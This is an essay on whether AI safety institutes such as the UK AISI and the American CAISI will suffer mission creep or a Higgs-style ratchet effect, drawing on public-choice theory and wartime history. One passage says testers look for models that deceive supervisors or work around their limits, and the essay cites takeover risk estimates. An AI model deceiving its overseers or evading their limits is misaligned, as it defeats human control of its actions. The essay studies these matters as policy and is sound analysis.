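# Mission Creep and the Ratchet Effect in AI Safety Agencies

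## The worry and the institutions it concerns

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Britain and the United States each set one up in 2023. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The American institute, an office of the Commerce Department, was also called the AI Safety Institute until it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. Both institutes work mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Much of the case for the institutes rests on the fear that such a model could help someone kill a great many people or could escape human control. The extreme form of that fear concerns existential AI risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently destroys humanity's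 prospects.

Some people accept that the state may act against an AI catastrophe but do not want an agency to do it. They expect mission creep, in which an agency takes on subjects it was not created to handle, such as speech, bias and industrial policy. They also expect what the economist Robert Higgs called a ratchet effect, in which government grows during a crisis and then shrinks only partway back.

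Much of this reasoning comes from public choice, the study of politics that assumes officials and voters respond to incentives as people in markets do. On that assumption, agency heads want to protect their budgets and advance their careers, and the lobbyists and legislators around them want to use the agency's powers for their own purposes. Gregory Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies the idea to technology and describes lawmaking there as slow, driven by interest groups and "prone to capture", because a large technology firm gains a great deal from a favourable rule while everyone else loses a little.

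### Testing and regulating

A test usually begins when a developer gives the institute access to a model, often before release. To find out whether the model could help someone make weapons, the testers ask it questions that would come up in making a pathogen or a nerve agent, and compare its answers with what experts know. To test its ability to carry out cyberattacks, they have it attack practice networks and record how far it gets. To assess the risk of losing control of the model, they look for signs that it deceives its supervisors or works around the limits set for it. The institute then reports to the developer and publishes some of what it found. In 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI said that they would give the American institute early access to their models, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

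A test report does not oblige the developer to act. A regulator with the power to license can keep a model off the market until the regulator is satisfied, and one with the power to fine can punish the developer after a release. A late licence therefore delays a release, while a late test report does not.

Lawfare reports that in 2026, after Anthropic's model Mythos had alarmed the US administration, some of its members suggested requiring a license before a model's release. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, wanted developers to prove a model safe first, as drug makers must for the Food and Drug Administration. The economist James Broughel, in *Rules for Robots* (2023), ranks registration and certification as less burdensome than licensing. The Federalist's *Biden’s AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024) quotes with alarm a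 draft bill that went much further than licensing, written by an advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy. The bill would have created an agency able to declare a state of emergency, seize model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and halt all frontier development. The article describes the bill as unlikely to pass.

Critics do not accept "it only tests" as a complete answer, because a government that funds, buys from and advises an industry can steer it without issuing a rule. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls this kind of control "regulatory dark matter" in its two-part 2026 series *Misalignment by design*. A voluntary test could work the same way if a developer believed that refusing it would mean losing a contract.

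Informal pressure is easy to allege but hard to show, because it leaves few traces. The Federalist's example is a Google paper on its Gemini model that mentions President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The mention is some evidence that Google was paying attention to the order, but much weaker evidence that the order changed how Gemini answers questions, which is what the article needs to establish.

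### The argument in premises

Many libertarians hold that the state may use force only to protect people's rights. This view still allows the state to act against risk. Someone who plays Russian roulette with an unwilling stranger wrongs the stranger even if the chamber is empty, and the police may take the gun away before he pulls the trigger. If releasing a model carries a real chance of mass death, the developer is in a similar position towards everyone alive. So a libertarian can accept the whole case for state action and object only to creating an agency to carry it out.

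1. Anyone who imposes a substantial risk of death on people who have not agreed to bear it violates their rights.
2. Some developers of frontier models impose such a risk on very large numbers of people, or soon will.
3. The state may use force to prevent violations of rights, so it may use force against those developers.
4. An agency that the state creates for this purpose will probably take on other subjects, grow, keep its emergency powers after the emergency, or pass to politicians who want it for something else.
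5. The resulting harm, above all in lost liberty, will probably exceed whatever safety the agency adds to what courts, criminal law and existing agencies could provide.
6. The state should therefore not create the agency.

Premise 1 depends on the word "substantial". Every driver imposes a small risk of death on the pedestrians he passes, and few libertarians would forbid driving. Whether frontier models pose a substantial risk depends on estimates that vary wildly, even for a single person. According to The Federalist, Paul Christiano, whom the American institute named its head of AI safety in 2024, believes there is a "50/50" chance of human extinction from AI. Paul Winfree, a former White House budget official, quotes him in National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* (2024) as putting the chance of an AI takeover that leaves most humans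 dead at 10 to 20 per cent. Either figure, if roughly right, is far above the risk anyone tolerates from a driver.

Premise 4 is a forecast about institutions, and history can bear on it. Premise 5 is harder to establish because it is a comparison, and an agency might creep a good deal and still be worth having. Broughel explains that the comparison is awkward when extinction is at stake, because almost any sacrifice can look justified by a small chance of saving humanity. Taken alone, that favours the agency. But he also points out that a global totalitarian regime would itself be a kind of existential threat. If the loss of liberty could be worldwide and permanent, the agency's opponent can treat it as comparable to the catastrophe. A testing office with no power to forbid anything is a long way from such a regime, so this version of premise 5 needs an account of how the office could develop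 into one.

Premise 5 also depends on the state having other means. Dickinson would rely on the general law of tort, contract and crime. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, would use the existing government before "adding another federal bureaucracy". He counts 2.2 million civilian workers in 436 federal departments. These proposals fit fraud or a faulty car much better than a disaster that might leave nobody to sue.

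### Four predictions in one premise

People who argue for premise 4 tend to run four predictions together. Each needs its own evidence.

| Prediction | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| New subjects | An institute that began with weapons, hacking and loss of control moves into political bias, misinformation or trade policy on its own initiative | Its tests stay with the original subjects for years, or it turns down work outside them |
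| Larger size | Its staff, budget or legal powers grow faster than the number and difficulty of the models it has to test | Its budget stays flat or falls, or grows only with the workload |
| Persistence after the crisis | Emergency controls remain in force when the danger that justified them has passed | Officials withdraw the controls, and powers and spending return to roughly their earlier path |
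| Redirection | A new president or minister changes what the institute is for | Its purpose survives a change of government |

Mission creep and growth can each happen without the other. An institute with a fixed budget can drop its work on pathogens and take up chatbot bias, or it can triple in size while keeping to its original subject. The economist William Niskanen assumed that the head of a bureau seeks the largest budget the legislature will grant. This assumption, called budget maximization, directly concerns an agency's size. It gives a reason to expect new subjects only if taking them on is the way to get the money.

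Persistence is hard to test for different reasons. Higgs's theory allows for retrenchment, the stage after a crisis in which some emergency powers and spending are withdrawn, so a partial withdrawal does not refute it. Testing persistence also requires knowing when the crisis ended, which is usually possible after a war. But AI models grow more capable every few months, so a government can always claim, perhaps truthfully, that the danger remains.

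Redirection is a change in an agency's purpose made by elected officials, whether or not its size or powers grow. It differs from the rest in who drives the change. In the usual public-choice story, an agency expands because its own staff and clients want it to, whereas staff may oppose a redirection. Evidence for redirection can therefore be evidence against entrenchment, because an agency that a minister can easily redirect is not deeply entrenched. Thierer noted in 2024 that a different president could change Biden's order "with the stroke of a pen". Turner Loesel recalls in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* (2026) that President Trump did so within hours of taking office in January 2025. This ended frontier developers' duty to share safety test results with the government. Libertarians may or may not find such reversals reassuring, since an agency that changes direction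 so readily could change again for the worse.

One can measure creep only against an agency's mandate, the tasks and powers that a law, an order or a minister gives it. Thierer complained that the text of the 2023 order already contained open-ended language about "algorithmic discrimination", which he thought made way for a new regulatory regime without authority from Congress. If an agency works on bias because its founding text mentions bias, its mandate was broad from the start and the work is not creep. Better drafting can fix a broad mandate, but creep in the strict sense would be harder to prevent, because an agency could expand beyond even a narrow one.

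### The critics and the risk

The best-known statement of the worry that safety will turn into speech control comes from Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z. "The slippery slope is not a fallacy, it's an inevitability," he wrote in a June 2023 essay on the firm's website. He argues that once a framework exists for restricting even the vilest content, government agencies and pressure groups demand that it cover whatever they dislike. He bases this on disputes over social media moderation. Fortune (2023) observed that he gave no specific example of AI censorship that had gone too far, and that he accepted some limits himself, such as a bar on incitement to violence.

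The evidence is an analogy to outsiders pressuring platforms. Extending it to an agency that tests for bioweapons requires assuming that the methods for withholding a dangerous recipe would work equally well for withholding an opinion. That is technically plausible, since a developer can train a model to refuse either, but it is little evidence of whether an institute would ask developers to withhold opinions.

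Andreessen does not hold the position set out in the premises above, because he rejects premise 2. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error" and says a machine is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023) reproduces a passage in which he does grant that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm.

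The two magazine articles of 2024 deny the catastrophe as well. The Federalist dismisses it as "science fiction" and accuses the Biden administration of choosing to "weaponize a previously neutral executive agency", the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which housed the new institute. Its main evidence is Christiano's appointment. The Federalist sees work on extinction risk as already the takeover, while someone who accepts premise 2 would see hiring a specialist in that risk as part of the institute's job and would consider work on political speech to be mission creep.

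Winfree, who calls the fear "apocalyptic thinking", objects on different grounds that Congress never authorized the institute or voted it any money, and that its funds came out of programmes meant for other things, including $10 million from a fund for upgrading government technology. He also thinks that the large AI companies, which had just asked Congress to make the institute permanent, hoped to use it against their competitors. Using an agency this way is capture, which can happen even if the agency stays on its subject and hires no one. Andreessen makes the same charge when he sorts the supporters of regulation into sincere "Baptists" and profiteering "Bootleggers". Capture is a public choice problem, but it should not count as evidence of mission creep.

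Within a year, the charge of censorship had moved from opinion pages into government. When the American institute dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security", according to Platformer.

Thierer and the Competitive Enterprise Institute tend to set the catastrophe aside rather than deny it. Thierer told a House subcommittee in March 2024 that too much of the debate dwelt on hypothetical worst cases from science fiction. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarizes his position as allowing experimentation unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat. His answer could change with the evidence under that test, but he concluded firmly at the time that America "does not need a Department of AI now", a line that R Street Institute's *We absolutely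 do not need an FDA for AI* repeats.

The 2026 series goes further. It concedes that the law of liability for harmful new technologies may have been neglected, but it locates the greatest danger in "government becoming more powerful through AI" and calls for the machinery of AI governance to be stopped before it becomes established. Wayne Crews, author of a related report, writes more bluntly in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Report*, "The greatest AI threat isn't technological, it's political." He mostly targets subsidies, government control of data centres and new welfare programmes, and says little about small testing offices. The series predicts that the resulting losses of liberty will be very hard to reverse, but this is a warning about an entitlement state, not a finding about safety agencies.

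Fewer critics grant the risk. Broughel, writing for the same think tank in 2023, calls existential risk hypothetical but worth evaluating, and says it may need more aggressive remedies than ordinary harms do. He asks for a demonstration that widespread, irreversible harm is possible and relatively likely. If shown this, he would consider bans, strict licensing or audits, because "extreme solutions can sometimes make sense". He is therefore closer to premises 1 to 3 than any other critic here, which is why he does not draw the conclusion.

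Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, is sceptical of existential risk in general, but he admits on the comment page of his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that an AI-designed bioweapon is a plausible way for humanity to die. He still opposes most regulation. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he worries "we'll lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic" and so bring about the world we were trying to avoid. One of his readers applies that worry to a planned White House order on reviewing models before release, hoping for a "light-touch check-in" but fearing something that could harden into full regulatory control under later administrations. The reader's fear is that the review would both persist and be redirected, which could happen whether or not the agency's own staff wanted it.

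## How a crisis leaves government larger

The fear that an emergency check on AI models would become permanent control applies a theory that Higgs set out in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), which follows the growth of the United States federal government through two world wars and the Great Depression. He argued that under certain conditions a national emergency leads government to extend its control over the economy or to replace the market outright. In *The Legacy of Robert Higgs*, Coyne explains Higgs's argument that citizens call on the government to "do something", and that the supply of controls rises with the demand for them.

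### The five stages

Higgs drew the ratchet as a line on a graph (Figure 4.1 of the book), and Lanke (2014) reproduces his description in *Crisis and Leviathan by Robert Higgs*. The horizontal axis is time, and the vertical axis is the logarithm of "an ideal index of the size of government". Equal distances on a logarithmic scale represent equal percentage changes, so a government that grows by the same percentage every year appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means faster growth.

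The line has five segments. During precrisis normality (AB), government grows at its ordinary rate. It grows abruptly during the expansion (BC), and the emergency apparatus reaches its full extent in maturity (CD). Retrenchment (DE) removes some of that apparatus. In postcrisis normality (EF), ordinary growth resumes from a new starting point.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the stages fit together. Suppose the index is 100 in year 0 and grows by 3 per cent a year, and a war begins in year 10.

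| Year | Point on the graph | Index without the war | Index with the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | B, the war begins | 134 | 134 |
| 12 | C, expansion ends | 143 | 250 |
| 14 | D, maturity ends | 151 | 260 |
| 17 | E, retrenchment ends | 165 | 200 |
| 30 | F | 243 | 294 |

In year 17 the index is 200, below its peak of 260 but above its prewar level of 134. Without the war, government would have grown to 165 by then, so the ratchet is the gap between 165 and 200, which is 21 per cent. Comparing year 17 with the peak or the prewar level does not show a ratchet. If retrenchment had continued down to 150, government would have been larger than before the war but smaller than if the war had never happened. After year 17 both series grow by 3 per cent a year, so the gap stays at 21 per cent permanently, and on a logarithmic graph the new line runs parallel to the old one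 and above it.

Historians cannot observe the column without the war, so they have to infer it, usually by extending the earlier trend. Their estimate of the war's effect depends heavily on that guess. If government growth would have risen to 5.8 per cent a year after year 10 anyway, perhaps because the population was ageing, government would have reached 200 by year 17 in peace, and the war would have added nothing.

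Simple totals of government size are weak evidence for a ratchet effect. Hall and Yonk (2025), in *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect*, note that federal employment rose from 1.9 million in 1950 to 3 million in 2024. The American population more than doubled over the same years, so the federal workforce shrank relative to the population. Local government employment rose much faster, from 3.5 million in 1955 to nearly 15 million, even though local governments do not fight wars.

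### The First World War

Higgs begins with a crisis that did not enlarge government, the depression of the 1890s. Grover Cleveland's administration offered no work relief and fixed no farm prices, though it intervened vigorously against labour unrest in Chicago. Higgs attributes both choices to the dominant ideology of the time, which held that the federal government should keep order, protect the currency and leave most economic decisions to private owners. Political and business elites changed their minds over the next twenty years, the Progressive Era, and by the end of it, Higgs writes, their ideology "positively insisted on" an active government.

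Congress passed the main emergency powers in the summer of 1916, while the United States was still at peace. The National Defense Act let the president, in war or when war was imminent, place orders that factories had to put ahead of all their other business. An owner who refused such an order at a price the Secretary of War judged reasonable committed a felony and could lose possession of his plant. A sentence or two in the roughly fifty-page Army Appropriations Act allowed the president to take over any transport system in wartime. Sixteen months later the government used that provision to seize the nation's private railroads.

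When the United States entered the war in April 1917, few men volunteered. The Regular Army enlisted 4,355 in the first ten days, and by 24 April the total had reached only 32,000, a sixth of what the War Department wanted. The government turned to conscription, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1918. Congress also passed the Espionage Act and the Sedition Act. According to Lanke, people went to jail under these laws merely for questioning whether the draft was constitutional. Emergency government had expanded into controlling speech, as critics of an AI agency fear, but this happened through new laws and prosecutions and had little to do with any agency outgrowing its task.

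The federal government gave up much of its wartime power after the armistice. The draft lapsed, and Congress repealed the Sedition Act and returned the railroads to their owners in 1920, though the law that returned them also widened the Interstate Commerce Commission's control over their rates. The Espionage Act stayed in force. So did the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which Franklin Roosevelt cited in March 1933 to close the nation's banks during a peacetime crisis, a use Congress had not had in mind.

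### Why retrenchment stops short

One of Higgs's explanations is that emergency methods hide their costs from voters. A government that relies on volunteers must pay enough to attract them, and taxpayers see the bill. If it drafts people instead, it can pay less, and the conscripts bear the rest of the cost by giving up work they would have preferred. The economist John Maurice Clark defended wartime controls on roughly these grounds, arguing that prices and wages alone could have moved resources fast enough only with a huge increase in the returns to labour and capital. Higgs objects to such controls because much of their cost doesn't appear in the budget, so voters have less reason to demand an end to them. Income tax withholding works in a similar way because it takes the money before the worker receives it, and Coyne lists it among the wartime devices that tend to remain. Hidden costs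 seem to explain why governments choose commands during an emergency better than why they keep them afterwards, because a returning conscript knows what he gave up.

A crisis also creates new interests. In the Second World War the American armed services had more than eighteen thousand prime contractors, but a hundred firms received two-thirds of the business, and General Motors alone received 8 per cent. Higgs attributes this to officers wanting reliable goods quickly, which big firms could supply, rather than to a conspiracy. Once the firms had the business, they had reason to lobby for more. It is less clear how much their lobbying achieved. *The Political Economy of Redistribution in the U.S.* (Beetsma, Cukierman and Giuliodori, 2016) reports that defence spending fell from 43 per cent of GDP in 1944 to 6.8 per cent in 1948. Contractors did not prevent that fall, although the 1948 share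 was still more than four times that of the 1930s.

Legal precedent works more slowly. When a court upholds a power in wartime, the next use of it becomes easier to defend, and a law that nobody repeals remains available to later presidents, as the bank closures of 1933 showed. Higgs extends the point to the internment of Japanese Americans, arguing that it took away the same kind of right as the draft and the wartime economic controls, so nobody should be surprised that the Supreme Court allowed all three. Many historians deplore the internment but approve of the other two.

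He gives most weight to ideology, people's beliefs about what government should do. Coyne describes three ways a crisis changes these beliefs. When the government withdraws some controls, people are reassured that emergency government does not destroy all freedom, and they accept the remaining controls more easily. Those who gained from the new arrangements come to approve of them. Officials also get better at running the controls, which then irritate people less, and eventually there are adults who have never lived without them.

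The Depression is Higgs's main example. Most Americans concluded that Roosevelt's policies had saved the country, and Higgs thinks they were wrong. In a 1997 paper he argued that the New Deal prolonged the slump by making investors afraid for their property, and he pointed to opinion polls from 1939 to 1941 and the yields investors demanded on long-term corporate bonds. He also doesn't accept that the war brought prosperity. Unemployment fell largely because the armed forces took 16 million people, 10 million of them conscripts, and he found that national output excluding military spending fell between 1942 and 1944.

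If he is right about this, voters learned a false lesson and the larger state rests on a mistake. If the New Deal did help many of the people who voted for it, they learned from experience and kept what had worked. Government would go through the same five stages in either case, so a ratchet is not evidence that anything has gone wrong.

### The spending record

Economists have mostly tested the theory on public spending, for which long data series exist. In 1961, before Higgs, Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman described a "displacement effect" in British spending, in which wars accustom people to taxes they would previously have rejected. Later studies differ on how general the effect is.

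In 1998 Hugh Rockoff, an economic historian who called his admiration for Higgs's book "immense", examined civilian spending around several American wars and found little evidence of a ratchet, according to Beetsma and colleagues. They also describe a 2010 study by Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage that comes closer to supplying the missing column in the table above, because it compares countries that fought in the First World War with countries that did not. Top income tax rates rose much more in the countries that fought, both during the war and after it. The neutral countries give some idea of what would have happened without the fighting, which data from a single country cannot do.

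Beetsma and colleagues studied transfers, which are mostly payments, such as pensions and veterans' benefits, that people receive without doing current work in return. Their figures for the United States, measured as shares of GDP, show why the Second World War attracts so much attention.

| Share of GDP | Late 1930s | Wartime extreme | After the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | about 1.5% | 43% (1944) | 6.8% (1948) |
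| Federal revenue | about 7% | 19.6% (1943) | 14.5% to 18% |
| Federal transfers | about 2% | under 1% (1943) | around 5% or more |

They separated yearly rises in the defence share from yearly falls and estimated how transfers moved in each case, allowing for unemployment, economic growth and the number of people over 65. Rising defence spending had no significant effect on transfers, while falling defence spending came with a significant increase. If war had merely postponed transfers, they would have dropped when defence spending rose and recovered by a matching amount when it fell. From 1940 to 1950, the net result was a rise in transfers of almost 4 per cent of GDP.

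The laws of the period fit the estimate. Congress passed the G.I. Bill for returning servicemen in June 1944. In 1950 it brought about 10 million more people into Social Security, and the average monthly pension rose from $26.00 to $43.86. But when Beetsma and colleagues started their sample in 1952, after the war and its immediate aftermath, they no longer found a ratchet, even though the later sample still contains the Vietnam War and most of the Cold War. Their result is good evidence about the effect of one enormous war, but it does not support the idea that every military build-up leaves transfers higher.

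Their explanation, which also differs from Higgs's, depends on who decides what Congress votes on. Suppose, to simplify their model with invented numbers, that the leaders of Congress want taxes at 6 per cent of national income and the typical voter wants 12. Before the war taxes stand at 6, and the leaders hold no vote on raising them. The war pushes taxes up to 16. The leaders would like to go back to 6, but 16 is closer to the typical voter's ideal, so he would rather keep the wartime rate. The lowest rate he will accept is 8, which is as far below 12 as 16 is above it, and the leaders settle for that. Taxes end up higher than before the war even though the leaders and the voter still want the same rates as before.

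On this account, the war changed only the fallback position. The Depression had already made voters want redistribution, but wealthier congressional leaders held it in check until the taxes raised for the war made it possible. This is not evidence that a ratchet occurs because officials cling to power or because the public has come to like controls.

In the working paper *Post-WWII Redistribution in the US*, Granese, Pistoresi and Salsano (2024) ran the same regressions on the same data to test whether the state of the economy mattered. They divided the years by whether output per head had grown by more than about 1.6 per cent the year before. After faster growth, a one-point fall in the defence share came with a rise of about 0.2 points in transfers, compared with 0.12 points after slower growth. After slower growth, transfers also rose when defence spending rose, a pattern they call a "reverse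 ratchet". They conclude that the post-war boom paid for the lasting increase.

These results are fragile. When Granese and colleagues accounted for booms, the ratchet was no longer statistically significant over the full period from 1931. It became significant again only when they dropped the early 1930s, which also raised their estimate of the reverse effect from 0.58 to 1.00. An estimate that changes this much when six years are removed is not very reliable. Still, the paper makes it harder to treat the ratchet as a simple consequence of war.

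A ratchet can also appear without any emergency. In *Cyclical Ratcheting in Government Spending*, Hercowitz and Strawczynski (2004) used data from 22 OECD countries from 1975 to 1998 to compare years when a country grew faster than its own average with years when it grew more slowly. In the working-paper version, Hercowitz and Strawczynski (2001) estimate that when growth is one percentage point below average, the ratio of central government spending to GDP rises by about 1.77 per cent. When growth is one point above average, the ratio falls by only 0.74 per cent. A bad year followed by an equally good one therefore leaves the ratio 1.03 per cent higher, which would raise spending from 30 per cent of GDP to about 30.3 per cent.

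This does not continue indefinitely, because in their estimates higher spending slows further growth. The cumulative effect is about 2 per cent of GDP. Average spending in these countries rose by 8.5 percentage points between 1974 and 1998, so the ratchet could account for roughly a quarter of the increase. Individually, 16 of the 22 countries had a positive ratchet, but it was statistically significant only in the United States, Canada and Japan. Hercowitz and Strawczynski suspect the cause is interest groups, which can resist cuts more easily when tax revenue is plentiful. This public choice explanation supports one part of Higgs's theory, that governments give back less than they took. It does not show whether they keep emergency powers, since ordinary recessions seldom create any.

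Their data also show how large a government can become without fighting. Sweden stayed out of both world wars, and its central government spent 40.7 per cent of GDP in 1998. The American figure was 19.8 per cent, though it leaves out the states. Higgs can accept this because, as Hall and Yonk point out, his framework allows for other causes of growth alongside crises. Allowing for them is sensible, but it means that total spending alone can never show how much the crises contributed.

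### Powers that cost little

Higgs objects to budget-based tests of his argument because spending and staff numbers measure the scale of government but not its scope, the range of things it has the power to do. Coyne gives the example of an agency with a small budget and extensive powers over citizens. The railroad clause of 1916 is a fair illustration, since it cost nothing to enact but gave the government enough power to take over an industry. The Patriot Act of 2001 is a more familiar example.

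The reply is sound but limited, and it matters for an AI testing institute, whose budget would be tiny beside a defence department's whatever powers it held. But it makes the theory harder to test, because the vertical axis of Higgs's graph is an ideal index combining scale and scope, and nobody has built one. If rising expenditure counts as confirmation while flat expenditure is taken to mean only that government grew in some other way, no budget could count as evidence against the theory.

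Higgs's reliance on ideology makes his theory harder to test. He needs it to explain why the crisis of the 1890s did not enlarge government and later crises did. But the theory can fit either outcome unless historians establish what people believed from independent evidence, such as speeches, party platforms or polls, rather than from what the government then did. His account of the Progressive Era offers such evidence, which supports his explanation of the First World War. Using the same method to predict a ratchet before it happens would be a stronger test.

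Pages of regulation are a poor measure of government's scope, though some people use them, because agencies have to publish repeals too. The Federal Register, in which the American government publishes its rules, grew from about 9,500 pages in 1950 to 90,402 in 2023, according to Hall and Yonk. They also cite *War and the Growth of Government*, a 2015 article by Colin O'Reilly and Benjamin Powell, as work that applies Higgs's framework to regulation. For people worried about government power, regulation is more useful to study than the defence budget.

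A historian could test the claim about scope more directly by listing each power the government took in the crisis, fixing the date when the crisis ended, and defining beforehand what would count as giving a power up. The list would then record which powers lapsed, which survived, and which ones officials used again for something else. The results for the First World War would be mixed. The draft, the Sedition Act and control of the railroads ended within a few years, while the Espionage Act and the law that Roosevelt used in 1933 did not. The list would not show whether Congress would have passed an espionage law without a war, but comparisons with similar countries that stayed at peace could help with that, as they did for taxes. The same kind of list could be kept for emergency action on AI models.

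The thesis is testable only if its defenders commit to a list of what counts as scope, rather than counting any growth that the budget figures miss.

### Repeated crises and nuclear weapons

In 2025 *The Independent Review*, a journal Higgs founded, published four papers extending his model. The contributors work within his framework, so their papers are better read as applications of the theory than as attempts to refute it.

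A paper by Elisha Denkyirah and Raymond March examines Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. According to Hall and Yonk, who introduce the collection, Denkyirah and March found that federal funding of the vaccines continued after the emergency had ended and public use had dropped sharply. The paper's title puts a question mark after "An Emerging Ratchet", which seems right. Governments closed schools and borders during the pandemic, and most of those restrictions ended, so continued vaccine purchases are a small remnant of the response.

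Another paper, by Ryan Yonk and Alec Stamm, treats relations between the United States and China since the 1970s as a ratchet with two governments. Each government's expansion serves as a crisis for the other, which expands in turn. Because the emergency never clearly ends, retrenchment has little chance to begin. If that is correct, the most durable emergency powers should be those that governments justify by pointing to a rival. A fourth paper, by Mikayla Novak, examines how people who profit from crisis measures ally with people who defend the measures on moral grounds.

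The most developed extension concerns nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Ratchet*, Coyne and Hall adapt the model to what they call "compounded" crises, in which a second emergency arrives before government has finished shrinking after the first. The United States set out to build an atomic bomb because of the danger from Nazi Germany. Germany surrendered in May 1945, before the bomb was ready, but the programme continued. The Cold War, and above all the Soviet Union's own nuclear weapons, then gave it a new purpose.

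Suppose a second crisis had struck in year 15 of the invented series from earlier, when the index had fallen from 260 to 240. The new expansion would have started from 240, and nobody would have found out whether the first retrenchment was going to stop at 200, which would have been a ratchet, or continue down to the old trend. Compounded crises describe the 1940s better than a single cycle does, but they make it impossible to separate the effect of the first crisis from that of the second.

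The American stockpile reached about 31,000 warheads in 1967 and then began to shrink, which does not fit easily with any theory of ever-growing government. *The Next Chapter in US Nuclear Policy* (2024) gives the reported figure as 3,750 active and inactive warheads, with about 2,000 more awaiting dismantlement. In Higgs's model, retrenchment follows the end of a crisis, but this reduction began more than twenty years before the Cold War ended.

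In Higgs's history, changes in ideology mostly help government grow, but they can also restrain it. Coyne and Hall use this restraining effect to help explain why no American president has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Their explanation is plausible for non-use, but the stockpile may have shrunk because more accurate missiles let the armed forces threaten the same targets with fewer warheads. Military planners could have made that change without losing any faith in the weapons.

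The reduction also looks different by Higgs's preferred measure, the scope of government power. The number of warheads has fallen by nearly nine-tenths, but a president can still order the use of those that remain, a power no president had before 1945.

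## Whether agencies seek larger budgets and wider tasks

Niskanen argued that an agency will be too large even without the kind of emergency that starts Higgs's ratchet, because the official who runs it wants a larger budget and knows more about its costs than the legislators who pay for it. He outlined this theory of bureaus in an article and expanded it in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), the book that later writers mostly attack or defend.

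In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, Niskanen (1968) listed what officials might want from their jobs, including salary, reputation, power, patronage and an agency that is easy to manage. He thought all of these rise with the agency's total budget. Even an official who cares only about the public interest needs money to change anything, so Niskanen treated the budget as a good enough proxy for every motive. His evidence was that the most distinguished public servants of recent years had greatly increased their budgets. This evidence is weak, because public servants may come to seem distinguished by running something large.

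He also noticed that a legislature grants an agency a lump sum for a whole year's activity rather than buying its work one unit at a time. The head of the agency can therefore offer a complete programme at a single price and leave the legislature to accept it or go without.

### The model and a worked example

Let Q be the amount of work a bureau does, such as the number of inspections it carries out in a year. Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, write the 1971 model with two equations. The most that the legislature will pay for Q is

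B = aQ − bQ²

and the lowest cost of producing it is

C = cQ + dQ².

All four constants are positive. The first inspections are worth about a each, and b sets how quickly further ones lose value. The first inspections cost about c each, and d sets how quickly the cost rises. Niskanen assumes that B also measures what the work is worth to society, so B − C is society's surplus.

The efficient amount is the one at which another unit would be worth exactly what it costs. Another unit is worth a − 2bQ and costs c + 2dQ. Setting these equal gives

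Q = (a − c) / 2(b + d).

The head of the bureau has no reason to stop there. He wants the largest B he can get, and his only limit is that B must be at least as large as C, because he has to deliver what he promised. When that limit binds, B equals C, so aQ − bQ² = cQ + dQ². Dividing by Q gives a − bQ = c + dQ, and therefore

Q = (a − c) / (b + d),

which is exactly twice the efficient amount.

Suppose that a = 100, b = 1, c = 40 and d = 1.

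| Output | Most the legislature will pay, B | Cost, C | Surplus, B − C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, the efficient amount | 1,275 | 825 | 450 |
| 30, the bureau's choice | 2,100 | 2,100 | 0 |
| 50, where B is largest | 2,500 | 4,500 | −2,000 |

The head of the bureau would like to produce 50 units but cannot pay for them, so he settles for 30. The thirtieth unit costs about 100 and is worth about 40. The bureau produces its 30 units as cheaply as anyone could, and an auditor would find no idle staff. The loss comes from producing too many units, including some that cost more than they are worth.

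The legislature would rather have 15 units, so the bureau's head must keep it from finding out that 15 would cost only 825. The economist David Friedman explains in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* that the bureau does this by exaggerating the cost of every smaller programme, which makes the large programme look like the only one worth buying.

The bureau does not always produce double the efficient amount. If every unit cost a flat 20, the efficient amount would be 40. The bureau would produce 50, a quarter too much, because beyond that point more work would not bring in more money. It would receive 2,500 for work that cost 1,000, leaving 1,500, most of its budget, to waste on unnecessary staff or comfortable offices.

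The model also explains the level of spending, not why spending rises from year to year, as Conybeare (1984) points out in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*. A bureau that has always been twice the efficient size need not be growing. In the model, a bureau grows only if something in the equations changes, and Niskanen expected officials to spend much of their time trying to change the demand for their work. If the head of the bureau in the example persuaded legislators that the danger was worse than they had thought, and *a* rose from 100 to 110, the bureau's output would rise from 30 to 35 and its budget from 2,100 to 2,625. If the official was right about the danger, the efficient output would rise too, from 15 to 17.5.

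Mission creep is harder still to derive from the model, because the model gives a bureau only one product, Q. Niskanen listed bureaus with several products among the subjects that still needed work. We could suppose that an official who has got all the money he can for one task will look for another, but this would be an addition to the theory. Niskanen's favourite remedy was competition between bureaus. He proposed that the government permit and encourage them to take up work that other bureaus were doing, which a critic of mission creep would oppose.

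### How much power the bureau has

The doubling result depends on a monopoly bureau that alone knows its costs and on a legislature that does not bargain. Niskanen later ran his own test using data on bureaus' appropriations. Conybeare reports that Niskanen found some bureaus received larger budgets after a merger than they would have received separately, and took this as evidence that larger size gives a bureau more power and raises its output. This evidence is modest, because a government may merge two bureaus when it has already decided to expand their work.

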